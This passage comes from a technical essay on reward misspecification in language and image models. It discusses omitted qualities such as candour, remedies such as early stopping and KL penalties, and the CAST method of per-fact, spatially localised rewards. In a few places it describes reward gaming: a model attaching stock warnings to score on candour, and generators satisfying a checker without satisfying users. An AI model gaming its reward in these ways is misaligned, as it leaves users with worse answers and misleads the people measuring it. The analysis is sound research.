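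The argument applies to scalar reward models too. If annotators like confident answers, a scalar model will learn to give lower scores to answers with caveats. A scalar model has no list of dimensions, whereas anyone who reads a list of named dimensions can at least see that candour is missing.

### Three ways to protect an omitted quality

A developer could add an overall preference head, as in SMORM, in the hope that general preferences cover what the list omits. In the example, suppose this head gives candour 0.3 times the weight of facts or clarity. The response with the highest reward then has about 4 words on uncertainty, and its value to the user is 15.9, which is better than 14.1 but well below the best possible value of 17.3. If annotators don't notice candour, the head doesn't help. A gate trained on preferences can't replace the head, because it can only reweight existing scores.

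SMORM's experiments don't test whether this remedy works for qualities that preferences also miss. The gold model was itself trained on preference data, so it would probably not detect a loss of candour that annotators had overlooked.

Developers can also revise the list during training. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the reward as optimisation proceeds can give better results than fixing it in advance. For the power-bank answers, this works if someone notices the missing caveats in time, which requires checking qualities that the reward doesn't measure. After each stage of training, independent reviewers could read a sample of answers without seeing the scores. If developers then add candour to the list, the language model might learn to score well on it by attaching the same stock warning to every answer.

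The remaining option is to limit optimisation by stopping early, choosing from fewer candidates or penalising KL divergence. Stopping at the early stage in the table would give almost the best possible value. But the developer can't tell from the reward when to stop, so they again need an independent measure of quality. A KL penalty discourages all changes to the answers, including to qualities that nobody listed. This helps preserve the starting model's useful caveats, but also its unnecessary ones. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, the penalty didn't produce a better gold score for a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

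### Separate checks and a single reward

Researchers can measure how far overall preferences cover a specific quality. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) scored 307,772 images from four image generators with PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices between images, and with GenEval 2, a benchmark. GenEval 2 splits each prompt into 3 to 10 small facts about objects, counts, attributes, actions and positions, and checks them one by one. For two images generated from the same prompt, the two methods agreed on which was better only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, depending on the generator, compared with 50% for random guessing.

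PickScore may still be right about what people like, since someone who asked for five power banks may choose an attractive picture of four. But a generator trained on PickScore alone gets almost no signal about the count, so an overall preference score would do little to keep the count correct.

Yu and Lu also argue that PickScore is a poor training signal because its scores are nearly all alike, with averages of 0.887 to 0.907 for the four generators. This argument is less convincing, because the training method they build on divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which stretches small differences. The larger problem is that those differences are such a poor measure of whether the image matches the prompt.

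They argue that merging the separate checks into one reward would bring the ambiguity back. Suppose the prompt asks for five power banks to the left of a suitcase. One image scores 0.9 for the count and 0.2 for the position, and another scores 0.2 and 0.9. Both total 1.1, so the generator can't learn from the total which part of each image to change. ArmoRM and VL-MDR have the same limitation in training, because the optimiser receives only the combined score, even though a developer can read the separate ones.

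CAST keeps the checks separate for longer. For each fact k, it standardises an image's score within the group of images generated from the same prompt, as GRPO does with whole rewards. The result, A_k, is positive if the image scores above the group average on that fact.

A vision-language model's attention then provides a map w_k of where in the image the evidence for that fact lies. The training signal at location p is

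M_p = Σ_k A_k · w_k,p

If the count is right but the position is wrong, the locations that matter most for the count get a positive signal and those that matter most for the position get a negative one. For text, the equivalent would be to apply answer B's low factuality score mainly to the sentence with the false limit.

The formula still adds up the checks at each location. If the maps for count and position cover the same power banks, a good count can cancel out a bad position there. If every map were uniform, every location would get the same total, as with a single merged reward. The method therefore depends on how well the attention maps separate the evidence for each check.

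Yu and Lu compared CAST with Flow-GRPO, an existing training method, to which they gave a single reward merged from the same kind of checks. Both methods used the same 128 prompts, with 16 images per prompt. On the benchmark's hardest prompts, CAST's improvement over the original generators was 1.93 to 3.07 times Flow-GRPO's. This supports keeping the checks separate, but CAST also standardises each check individually and directs the signal to particular regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging. The benchmark also scores images by the same protocol that supplied the reward, and a language model or image generator can learn to satisfy a checker without satisfying users.
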